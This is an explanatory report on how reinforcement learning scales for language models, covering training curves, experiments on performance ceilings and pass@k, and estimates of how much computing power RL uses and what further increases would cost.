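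This is valuable evidence for the developers' claims because it comes from a second company, includes software engineering as well as maths, and shows improvement lasting through very long training. Epoch AI had already described DeepSeek's R1 curve as roughly log-linear, so the pattern is evidently not limited to OpenAI.

The curves are much less useful for checking Ord's slope. Their horizontal axis counts training steps, which did not all use the same amount of computation. Microsoft AI first limited rollouts to 8,000 tokens, then doubled the limit four times to 128,000, so a step late in training could involve far more computation than an early one. A line that is straight when plotted against steps would be flatter when plotted against computation.

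The science and maths curve also spans more than one RL run. Small numerical differences between the software that generated rollouts and the software that trained the model sometimes built up until performance collapsed. Going back to an earlier version often didn't help because its parameters were already damaged. Microsoft AI instead took a fresh mid-trained model, trained it to imitate about a million of the old model's successful rollouts, and then resumed RL. It used the same procedure to transfer progress to newer and better base models.

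The long climb combines RL with repeated imitation and improvements in pretraining. It is good evidence that a developer can keep a model improving for a long time, which was Microsoft AI's goal, but poor evidence of how far RL can take one base model. It therefore doesn't contradict Millidge's view that gains on a single base model level off.

The report shows how much RL recipes have changed since DeepSeek's. Microsoft AI tried each problem 16 times and kept only those with a success rate between 5% and 80%. Each remaining problem then got 128 rollouts, eight times as many as DeepSeek used. Microsoft AI also penalized long answers, most heavily on easy problems, until it raised the length limit for the last time. These changes address two of the inefficiencies that skeptics had identified, uninformative rewards and unnecessarily long rollouts. The report doesn't measure how much these changes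 steepened the curve.

Adding science and maths problems to the software run improved the model's work on software and tool use, but the software tasks did not affect its performance in science and maths. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, the finished model scored 46.0%, compared with 59.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75.1% for GPT-5.4. Microsoft AI had built no training environments specifically for such work. The model still beat Sonnet 4.6 on AIME 2025, so a steep AIME curve is a poor guide to how RL is improving a model on other tasks.

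### A curve against length of reasoning

*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports another straight-line trend, this time in competitive programming. As RL went on, the model reasoned for longer, and its accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the average number of tokens it used. The pattern held across several RL configurations. The paper proposes using it to compare training recipes without running each one to the end, but claims the pattern only for one training setup.

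The horizontal axis is the length of the model's reasoning, so the curve doesn't show how much compute the training used. But together with the growth in response length during training, it suggests a possible reason for Ord's factor of two. If responses lengthen as steadily as R1-Zero's did, ten times as much RL compute makes them about 3.2 times longer, which is half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. If accuracy depended on length alone, the RL line would be exactly half as steep as the line for longer thinking.

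If longer answers explained o1's whole RL line, that would weaken the case that RL makes models better at each step of reasoning. OpenAI has not published the average length of o1's responses at each point on that line. But o3 scored higher than o1 at the same number of tokens, so something other than length had improved.

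## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning hits a ceiling

The curves that OpenAI and Microsoft AI have published end while scores are still rising, so they can't show whether RL eventually stops helping. Researchers have studied this on open models, where they can change one setting at a time and keep training long after it stops being worthwhile. Some experiments test whether scores level off with more RL. Others test whether RL teaches a model to solve problems that its base model could not solve at all. The results can differ, because a model could learn to solve new problems and then level off, or improve for a long time just by becoming more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

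### The ScaleRL experiment

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the largest public study of whether scores level off. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 maths problems, going through the same problems many times. Every 100 updates, the model attempted 1,000 other problems from the same collection, 16 times each, and the team recorded the share of correct answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores:

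$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

C is the computing power used for RL so far, and R(C) is the share of correct answers at that point. R₀ is the score before RL. A is the ceiling, which the score approaches but never passes. C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs around that point.

Suppose R₀ is 0.2, A is 0.6, B is 1 and C_mid is 1,000:

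| Computing power | Score | Gain from the last tenfold increase, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.4% | – |
| 100 | 23.6% | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 16.4 |
| 10,000 | 56.4% | 16.4 |
| 100,000 | 59.6% | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 60.0% | 0.4 |

The scores at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 lie on a straight line. A developer who extended that line would expect 72.7% at 100,000 but would get 59.6%.

The team combined the settings that worked best into a recipe called ScaleRL. In its longest run, the 8-billion-parameter model trained for 100,000 GPU-hours. The team fitted the curve to the first half of the run, which gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and the second half closely followed the prediction. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that uses 17 billion of its parameters for each token, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours correctly predicted the scores up to 45,000.

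These forecasts are a little less impressive than they sound, because they cover the part of the curve where performance changes little. In the longest run, B was 1.70 and C_mid about 10,900 GPU-hours. By the formula, the model had made 93% of its total possible gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% after 100,000, so the second half of the run added at most about 3 points. Predicting the flattening was still useful, since a straight line would have greatly overestimated the improvement. By the same formula, ten times more of the same training would have added less than 1.5 points, which makes this the clearest published case of an RL run close to its limit.

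### What raised the ceiling

The ceiling depended on the settings and on the size of the model.

| Version of ScaleRL | Ceiling | GPU-hours to reach half the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (8 billion parameters, rollouts of up to about 14,000 tokens, 768 rollouts per update) | 61.0% | 2,542 |
| Rollouts of up to about 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 11,272 |
| 2,048 rollouts per update | 64.5% | 10,909 |
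| Llama 4 Scout | 71.0% | 4,242 |

Three repeats of the standard run gave ceilings within 1.5 points of one another, so the team treats differences of less than 2 points as noise. Longer rollouts and larger batches both raised the ceiling by at least 2 points, but the model took more than four times as long to get halfway there. A developer who compared the versions only in a short trial would have picked the one with the lower ceiling. The larger model had the highest ceiling, and it beat the smaller one's best score using a sixth of the computing power.

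Numerical precision also had a large effect. When the team had the generating and training software compute the model's last layer more precisely, the ceiling of an early version of the recipe rose from 52% to 61%. This reduced a mismatch between the two programs, of the same kind that later made some of Microsoft AI's runs collapse. Changing the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into updates, also raised the ceiling substantially.

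Other choices mostly affected speed, including how to average over rollouts of different lengths, how to rescale rewards, and whether the chips that generate rollouts keep working while others update the model. The paper's summary also lists the choice of problems under speed, but in an early trial, dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time raised the fitted ceiling. When the team undid one improvement at a time in the finished recipe, nearly every version had about the same ceiling. Several of the improvements probably prevent the same breakdowns, so a recipe can do without any one of them.

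Some ceilings are therefore just the point where a training recipe stops working. The team's run with a recipe like DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more rollouts hit the length limit before the model had answered. Better engineering can fix this problem, so it is weak evidence about what RL can do.

The formula also helps assess Ord's argument that scores rise slowly with more RL. At its steepest point, the curve gains about 0.58 × B × (A − R₀) for each tenfold increase in computing power, or 23 points in the worked example. A recipe with a higher ceiling therefore tends to have a steeper slope, even if B stays the same. This supports Epoch AI's reply that the slope in OpenAI's early charts was a property of early methods.

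*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists training data, grader quality, context length and model architecture among the things that can raise a ceiling. Khatri and colleagues kept the data fixed, and their formula assumes that both the data and the model stay fixed. A single curve of this kind therefore doesn't describe training in which a developer keeps adding new problems and new kinds of tasks.

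### How reliable is a fitted ceiling?

Fitting a curve that has a ceiling will always produce an estimate of one, and that estimate can depend on the choice of curve. Khatri and colleagues tried fitting a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, to their longest run. The fit to scores between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 100%, but leaving out the scores before 5,000 GPU-hours lowered it to 74%. The S-shaped curve gave 64.5% both times, and the run did level off near there. The S-shaped curve was the right choice for this run, but they could confirm that only because they had completed the run.

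Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fitted a law with no such ceiling. They trained 63 versions of Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 maths problems. If L is the share of test problems that a model gets wrong, their law is

$$\log L = -k \log C + E$$

where k and E depend on the model's size. Each tenfold increase in computing power removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. If k were 0.1, for example, it would remove about a fifth of them. Taken literally, the law predicts that errors approach zero. It fitted the data very well, and coefficients estimated on models of up to 32 billion parameters predicted how fast the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. The same form also fitted Llama 3 models.

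The two studies don't really contradict each other. Tan and colleagues say their trend holds while performance rises quickly, and a curve that later flattens can look like a power law as it climbs. They use "saturation" to mean that k grows little above 32 billion parameters. Larger models still learned faster from RL, but by a shrinking margin. That differs from a score that stops rising as training continues.

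In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 200 updates and fitted both a log-linear curve and an S-shaped curve to the results. The two were nearly impossible to tell apart. They then continued training to 350 updates, which took almost twice the computing power. Results for a model trained only on maths stayed closer to the log-linear curve. When 5,000 coding problems were added to the same maths problems, the results began to flatten, as the S-shaped curve predicted. Forecasts were good for maths tests and worse for coding and planning.

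Training settings can also cause a plateau. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a run that seemed to have stopped improving. When the researchers restarted it from that point for 2,000 more steps with a constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

Performance seems to level off eventually when one model is trained with RL on one set of problems, and the longest run shows this convincingly. Short runs give much weaker evidence of a ceiling. Nobody has published a run on a leading developer's model long enough to estimate its ceiling.

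### Does RL only sharpen existing abilities?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) is the best-known evidence that RL teaches models nothing new. It compares base models with RL-trained versions by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. A high pass@1 means that a model is reliable, while a high pass@k for a large k means that it can solve the problem, even if it seldom does.

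To estimate pass@k, the researchers generate n attempts at a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of k attempts would include at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If 2 of 10 attempts at a problem are correct, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. Researchers then average each score over all the problems in a test.

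A hypothetical example shows how a model with a lower pass@1 can still score higher at large k. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of ten problems, and RL raises that chance to 60% on seven of them but lowers it to zero on the other three. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 42%. With 100 attempts per problem, though, the base model reaches 99%, while the RL-trained model can't exceed 70%. The two score about the same at 24 attempts. In this example, RL makes the model much more useful but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

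Yue and colleagues found this crossover repeatedly when they tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on maths, coding and problems with images. The RL-trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

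They also followed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model through training on 2,000 contest problems:

| RL updates | Pass@1 on the training problems | Pass@1 on new problems | Pass@256 on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 updates more than doubled the model's reliability on new problems and hardly reduced its range. Most of the narrowing came later, when the model was still improving quickly on the training problems but very little on new ones, which looks like overfitting. Each update used 128 problems, so by the end the model had gone through the 2,000 problems about 29 times. Tan and colleagues found that repeating problems up to 25 times did no noticeable harm and that 100 times caused overfitting. Overfitting is probably not the whole explanation,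 because pass@256 on the training problems also fell, from 67.2% to 64.3%.

Even if Yue and colleagues are right that RL only sharpens existing abilities, the table doesn't suggest that RL is near its limits. The base model could solve 69% of the new problems within 256 attempts, while the RL-trained model, after 450 updates, solved 28% on its first attempt. That leaves developers more than 40 points of possible improvement without any new ability. The gap was about as large for all six RL algorithms the researchers tested, which they took as a sign that current algorithms are far from the best possible.

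### Lucky guesses

A common objection is that a model given hundreds of attempts may solve a problem by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random 1,024 times would find the right answer at least once on about 64% of problems. That is about 19 of 30, as many as the RL-trained model solved. Real models don't guess this evenly, but a base model gives more varied answers than an RL-trained one, so the base model probably benefits more from luck.

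Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those a model solved less than 5% of the time. On the school-level problems in GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME, they first removed problems the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. The base model had a sound derivation for 5 of the 6 remaining hard problems that they could judge, and the RL-trained model for 4 of 6.

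These checks rule out luck as the explanation for most of the easier successes. The AIME sample is too small to show which model has the wider range. The coding results are stronger evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance, and the base models caught up there too. In one group of coding problems that the paper lists individually, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

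Later experiments have repeated the basic result. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), RL raised the pass@1 of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. That drop is small and would be a single problem on a 30-problem test. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* looks at 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterward. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

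### Evidence that RL can go further

NVIDIA's ProRL (2025) is the best-known experiment suggesting that there isn't a ceiling. According to Khatri and colleagues, the NVIDIA team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 updates and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. They limited how far the model could drift from a reference version, which they periodically reset, and took steps to keep its answers varied. They found that the trained model used solution strategies the base model had not shown and rivaled larger models on some tests. ProRL had longer training, more varied tasks and better protection against narrowing than the 450-update experiment, so it's hard to say which of these explains the different result.

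The results of Cheng and colleagues suggest that the choice of test explains much of the disagreement. They gave models up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On maths tests, RL usually raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, as Yue and colleagues had found. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the Qwen base model rarely solved, RL on maths problems raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The training data also mattered, since adding the 5,000 coding problems reversed the direction of the change on a set of programming contests.

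Agents may gain more from RL than models that only answer questions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) compared base and RL-trained models that could use tools to look things up. The RL-trained agent's lead widened as the number of attempts grew, whereas in maths it usually narrows. The improvement came mainly from how the agent used the information it found, and much less from what it searched for. RL may help more on tasks with several steps because the base model can have all the separate skills and still almost never use them in sequence.

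Cheng and colleagues also compared a model's strategies before and after RL. On 240 questions with 16 answers each, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the RL-trained model's answers followed a strategy absent from all 16 of the base model's answers to the same question. In one coding problem, the base model always compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 answers after RL used a faster binary search. The model had surely seen binary search in pretraining, but it used it on this problem only after RL.

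No pass@k test can settle whether this counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so nothing is strictly beyond a base model. Suppose RL raises the chance of solving a problem from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. Pass@1024 then rises from about 1% to almost 100%, and the problem seems to have gone from impossible to easy, although RL only made an existing solution more likely. Cheng and colleagues prove that such reweighting can widen or narrow a model's measured range. Yue and colleagues accept that even random typing would succeed with enough attempts, but they defend their test by noting that their base models succeeded within a realistic number.

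*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a more theoretical argument for a limit, which is that RL cannot learn from a problem the model never solves. This is true, but the argument treats each problem separately. As a model improves on problems it can sometimes solve, it may start to solve harder ones that once gave it no reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that developers can raise the limit this way by ordering problems carefully.

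The evidence from 2026 leans toward a mixed answer. Short RL on maths, where the base model is already strong, mostly makes the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. RL can expand the range of problems a model solves within a practical number of attempts when the base model rarely succeeds, the tasks require many steps, or the training is long and varied. A solution that a model would find once in 100,000 attempts is worth very little to a user, but customers will pay for a model that finds it reliably.

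### Applying RL to weaker and stronger base models

If RL depends on what the base model already does, it should work badly early in pretraining. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested this by training a model from scratch and applying RL to versions saved along the way. According to an earlier write-up, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), the model had 1 billion parameters and was pretrained on 50 billion tokens in total. After 4 billion tokens, RL raised its score on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. From about 10 billion tokens onward, RL alone did as well on pass@1 as the usual sequence of imitating worked solutions and then applying RL.

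Before 10 billion tokens, success depended heavily on the random seed, which sets the random choices in a run. Some runs didn't improve at all, and the team reported the best of four. On harder competition problems, RL added 5 to 10 points but never matched imitation. In the later version, Bansal and colleagues conclude that suitable pretraining data did more than a larger model to make RL effective.

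They also suggest that sharpening occurs when imitation has already shown the model the available solutions, leaving RL little to discover. When they applied RL directly to a base model, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. RL raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32 when the model had first imitated worked solutions to the same questions. Imitation can't fully explain the earlier results, because Yue and colleagues also applied RL directly to base models in their maths experiments. But the Qwen models they used were much stronger, and many of their crossovers came after far more than 32 attempts.

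In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to study the whole sequence of training, because a program can judge every move. They trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, had them imitate written-out lines of play, and then applied RL on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On some hard puzzles, it raised a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three choices, but on others it strengthened wrong moves. The two effects partly cancelled out, so pass@1 kept rising while pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models.

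Better pretraining made RL more productive. A model's pretraining loss predicted its score after a given amount of RL very well, and models pretrained on more games also improved faster with each tenfold increase in RL. The team found the same pattern in 14 versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on maths, with pretraining ranging from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. The better results from better starting points fit Millidge's view that RL moves a model only a short way from where it starts.

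Shen and colleagues also estimated how a developer should divide its computing power between pretraining and RL. The best share for RL grew with the total, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. If this trend continued, the best share for RL would be higher still for larger models. That is a long extrapolation from small chess models, and the estimate applies only to pass@1. For pass@16, more pretraining was often the better use of computing power.

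*IsoCompute Playbook* reports that the best number of rollouts per problem in RL rises with computing power and then levels off. The extra rollouts sharpen solutions to easy problems and widen the range of hard problems that the model can solve. A setting chosen in a small trial may therefore be wrong for a large run.

### From open models to the leading ones

Open experiments are useful for studying how RL works because researchers can repeat a run, remove one component and look inside the model, and outsiders can check the results. Some findings are likely to hold more generally because they appear in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models and in chess. One example is that RL makes models more reliable on problems they can already solve without widening the range of problems they can solve.

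These experiments are much less useful for finding a leading model's ceiling. ScaleRL's longest run used about as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, on newer chips, but trained a model about a hundredth of the size. In that run, the problems were all maths, and the model answered each in a single turn. Khatri and colleagues leave agents and longer interactions to future work. They also ran one test on maths and code together, in which both scores followed the predicted curves and the maths ceiling hardly changed.

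Open RL methods also lag behind those of the leading developers. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* compares open RL with open mixture-of-experts models, which are still far behind the leading developers' versions because the engineering is difficult and each experiment is expensive. If a developer has a better recipe, its ceiling is probably higher than the open experiments suggest. But it may also have already made improvements that open researchers have yet to find, which would make its next gains harder to get.

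The experiments support Amodei least on generalization. Tan and colleagues trained only on maths, and their models improved on both easy and hard maths tests but barely improved on coding and science. The larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues found that the same maths training moved a Qwen model's and a Gemma model's scores in opposite directions on many other tests. These results count against the idea that RL on one subject reliably improves performance on others. But Amodei's claim is about training on a wide variety of tasks, and no open experiment has come close to the variety available to leading developers.

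A ceiling for one recipe is therefore not a ceiling for RL in general. In these experiments, researchers raised the ceiling with a larger model, longer rollouts, larger batches and more precise arithmetic, and better pretraining also improved the results of RL. Leading developers can make all of these changes at once and add new tasks, but most of the changes take a lot of computing power. In ScaleRL, longer rollouts raised the ceiling by 3.5 points, but the model needed 4.4 times as much computing power to get halfway to it.

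## How much computing power reinforcement learning uses and how much room is left

Whether developers can keep scaling up RL depends on how much of their computing power it already uses. Developers and skeptics agree that RL started with very little, so the first increases required little extra computing power. They disagree about how many more increases are feasible.

### How small the first RL stages were

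When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of the computing power used in training, according to Epoch AI. In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI collected the few public figures on the RL stages of early reasoning models.

| Model | RL computation (FLOP) | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | 4 × 10¹⁹ | Less than 0.01% |
| NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | About 10²³ | Less than 1% |
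| DeepSeek-R1 | About 6 × 10²³ | About 20% |

Microsoft and NVIDIA needed little RL partly because their models had first imitated solutions written by other reasoning models, so R1 better indicates how much RL a leading model needed. Its RL stage cost about $1 million by this estimate, while leading developers often spent tens of millions of dollars on pretraining a model, as Epoch AI pointed out in another 2025 essay.

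The R1 estimate is probably much too high. It is based on the model generating about 2 trillion tokens during RL, but DeepSeek later reported only about 5.3 million rollouts for R1-Zero. That would mean about 377,000 tokens per rollout, but the length limit never went above 65,536. Judging by how response length grew during training, the average was perhaps 7,000 tokens, for a total of about 37 billion. DeepSeek's model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and generating a token and then learning from it takes about 8 operations per parameter. R1-Zero's RL therefore took around 10²² FLOP, or 0.3% of the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used for pretraining. This leaves out R1's own RL stages, but they would have to be more than 50 times as large as R1-Zero's to match the estimate.

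RL's share of training is larger in money than in operations. R1-Zero took about 100,000 GPU-hours, or $200,000 at You's price of $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining cost about $6 million at the same price, so RL took about 3% of the money but only 0.3% of the operations. The shares differ because RL involves generating text one token at a time, and chips do far fewer operations per hour when they do this. RL's percentage of training therefore depends heavily on whether it is measured in operations or chip time.

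A cost of $200,000 is within the $100,000 to $1 million range that Amodei gave in January 2025, although You was unsure whether Amodei had particular models in mind. Amodei expected companies to spend hundreds of millions of dollars next. At DeepSeek's pretraining costs, that would buy 10²⁶ FLOP or more, about as much as the largest whole training runs used at the time.

### Why the first increases were almost free

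The table sets the cost of pretraining at 1 and raises RL spending tenfold in each row.

| RL spending | Total cost | Increase in total cost | RL's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.82 times | 50% |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times | 91% |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times | 99% |

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on pretraining and $1 million on reinforcement learning. Increasing the computing power used for reinforcement learning tenfold would cost an extra $9 million the first time, $90 million the second and $900 million the third. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, each tenfold increase adds the same number of points.

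Ord calls the early increases a great deal for a company with many users, because getting the same gains from longer reasoning would have cost far more. He thinks that by October 2025, RL had grown about a millionfold while the cost of training had at most doubled. Another millionfold increase would multiply the cost of training by about a million. (Starting from parity, where RL and pretraining cost the same, it would be half a million, which is just as unaffordable.)

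The past millionfold increase is less remarkable than it sounds, because its size depends on where the count starts. Ord puts pretraining at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, and a millionth of that is 10¹⁹, even less than Microsoft used for Phi-4-reasoning. Any new method starts with almost no computing power, so its use can grow by an enormous factor before it costs much.

The arithmetic shows that progress per dollar in 2024 and 2025 is a poor guide to later years. RL may still be a good investment once spending on it matches spending on pretraining, but large increases in RL will then add substantially to the total bill, so the case for them will depend on how the results compare with those from pretraining. Ord's estimate that scores rise slowly with RL therefore matters little while RL is 1% of the bill, but becomes very important by the time that share reaches half.

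### When the fast growth was due to end

Josh You also estimated when RL would reach the limit set by a developer's total computing power. OpenAI had taken four months to increase RL computing power tenfold from o1 to o3, while the largest training runs were growing only about fourfold a year. If RL kept growing at that pace, it would match the largest runs "perhaps within a year", and each further tenfold increase would then take about 20 months.

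If reinforcement learning compute grows tenfold every four months, it grows a thousandfold in a year. The largest training runs grow fourfold in that time, so the gap between the two shrinks by a factor of 250 a year, or a factor of ten every five months. Josh You thought the gap was probably less than a thousandfold, which would take at most 15 months to close.

The forecast depends on an uncertain starting point and an uncertain pace. It uses R1 as a stand-in for o1, because OpenAI never disclosed how much RL compute o1 used. The four months between o1 and o3 are counted from o1's full release in December 2024, and counting from the September preview gives seven. The table shows how long after o3's release in April 2025 RL would have needed to reach the scale of the largest training runs, assumed here to be 10²⁶ FLOP.

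| RL computation for o1 | Tenfold growth every 4 months | Tenfold growth every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²³ FLOP (the R1 estimate) | 6 months | 13 months |
| 10²² FLOP (close to R1-Zero) | 15 months | 32 months |

Three of the four combinations give a date before the end of 2026, so You's forecast holds up fairly well even if the R1 estimate was far too high. The forecast depends more on the pace than on that estimate, and the pace comes from a single pair of models.

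One of You's main caveats was that the many experiments needed to find out which problems and rewards work may use far more computing power than the final run. If every larger run needs proportionately larger experiments, RL may not scale as far as the final run's computing power suggests. The other was that suitable problems could run out. But better data and algorithms may have caused most of the progress so far, in which case models could keep improving quickly after the growth in computing power slows. In You's view, o3 was very likely not at the limit of either scale or ability.

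Developers have since found many more problems to train on, at least for software. SemiAnalysis describes an automated pipeline that began with 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub and ended with 21,336 usable tasks, a yield of under 5%. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model, about a tenth as many as the software environments Microsoft AI later had for MAI-Thinking-1. Website replicas cost about $20,000 each, or $2 million per hundred. OpenAI has bought hundreds and can reuse them for later models. By December 2026, Anthropic had thousands of RL environments, according to 机器之心.

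The price of tasks is unlikely to stop the next increase in computing power for reinforcement learning in software, but it could in the natural sciences. A model can attempt a coding task 64 times at trivial cost, while a single biology experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars and take hours, by SemiAnalysis' figures, and some take days.

Time is another constraint, because RL updates happen one after another. If a round of rollouts takes 15 minutes and each update needs a new round, 10,000 updates take over 100 days, and ten times as many would take almost three years. Developers can avoid some of this delay by using more rollouts per update, or by updating the model while its slowest rollouts are still running. SemiAnalysis reports that the second technique can double the number of updates in the same time. But the extra computing power has to go into larger batches or longer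 rollouts, which may help less than more updates would.

### The Grok 4 chart

The first public sign that RL had caught up with pretraining in compute came in July 2025, two months after You's forecast. xAI's launch video for Grok 4 included a chart of pretraining and RL compute, which Ord read as suggesting that the two were about equal. He didn't think OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had reached that point by October, but thought they were "probably not far off".

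A chart from a product launch is weak evidence of the exact ratio. xAI's rivals may also have been using RL quite differently. But if Ord read the chart correctly, xAI could no longer greatly increase RL for a model of Grok 4's size without also greatly increasing the total computing power used in training. With the same chips and the same training time, the next tenfold increase in RL would require 1.1 million chips instead of 200,000, and the one after that about 10 million.

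Ord gives the example of a millionfold increase in computing power, which would take five years of the world's electricity. That example has little bearing on whether a developer should pay for the next tenfold increase.

### Where developers stood in 2026

SemiAnalysis' estimates from January 2026 suggest that developers differed widely in how much computing power they used for post-training. It thinks Google probably used less than 5% as much for post-training Gemini 2.5 Pro as for pretraining it. By its estimates, Google used more for Gemini 3, but still little compared with other leading developers, and Alibaba's Qwen team used around 5% as much for post-training as for pretraining. These figures cover all post-training, so those for RL alone must be lower.

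If post-training uses 5% as much compute as pretraining, a developer can increase it tenfold while raising total training compute by only 43%. A twentyfold increase would bring post-training level with pretraining and raise the total to 1.9 times its original level. Google and Alibaba therefore still had room for about one tenfold increase without greatly raising total compute, when other developers may have had none. This is also some evidence against Ord's guess that Google was close to parity, although Gemini 2.5 Pro was already an older model when he made it.

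The leading developers' total computing power has kept growing at about the rate Josh You assumed. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected another year of roughly fourfold growth and cited testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

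Anthropic's individual training runs were much smaller than these budgets suggest. In December 2026, McCandlish said that most of that year's Claude models had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, in a statement accompanying an essay by Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training and RL, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

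In 2025, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a correction quoted by Willison. The company added that future models would be much bigger, so outsiders had reason to expect larger runs by 2026. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, had guessed that the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He now thinks Anthropic trained them with the equivalent of about 25,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, half as many as he had previously estimated.

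Nesov also noted that "most" allows exceptions. Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and Opus 5.5 probably could have too. The disclosure is therefore better evidence about Anthropic's ordinary models than about its strongest ones, which may have used the most RL compute.

Kaplan attributes the small totals to rapid progress in algorithms, according to 机器之心. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in any one run, even if nothing restricted its pace. He still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL need so much of it.

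### What a smaller total means for the room left

Anthropic has not disclosed how much of a typical training run is RL. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how they allocate computing power. Anthropic estimated that in one week in July, safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development (R&D), and AI-driven R&D used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). RL's share cannot be calculated from these figures.

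The missing share determines how much the next increase in RL will cost. If RL makes up a fraction s of a run's compute, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 1 + 9s. The table applies this formula to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which costs about $200 million at the rate DeepSeek paid for pretraining.

| RL's share of the run | Cost of the run with 10 times more RL | Cost with 100 times more RL |
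|---|---|---|
| 10% | $380 million | $2.2 billion |
| 50% | $1.1 billion | $10 billion |
| 90% | $1.8 billion | $18 billion |

These cost estimates are probably too low, because RL uses chips less efficiently. If RL were as inefficient as it was for R1-Zero, a run that was half RL would cost about $10 billion after a single tenfold increase. Newer chips and better software should have reduced this inefficiency, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

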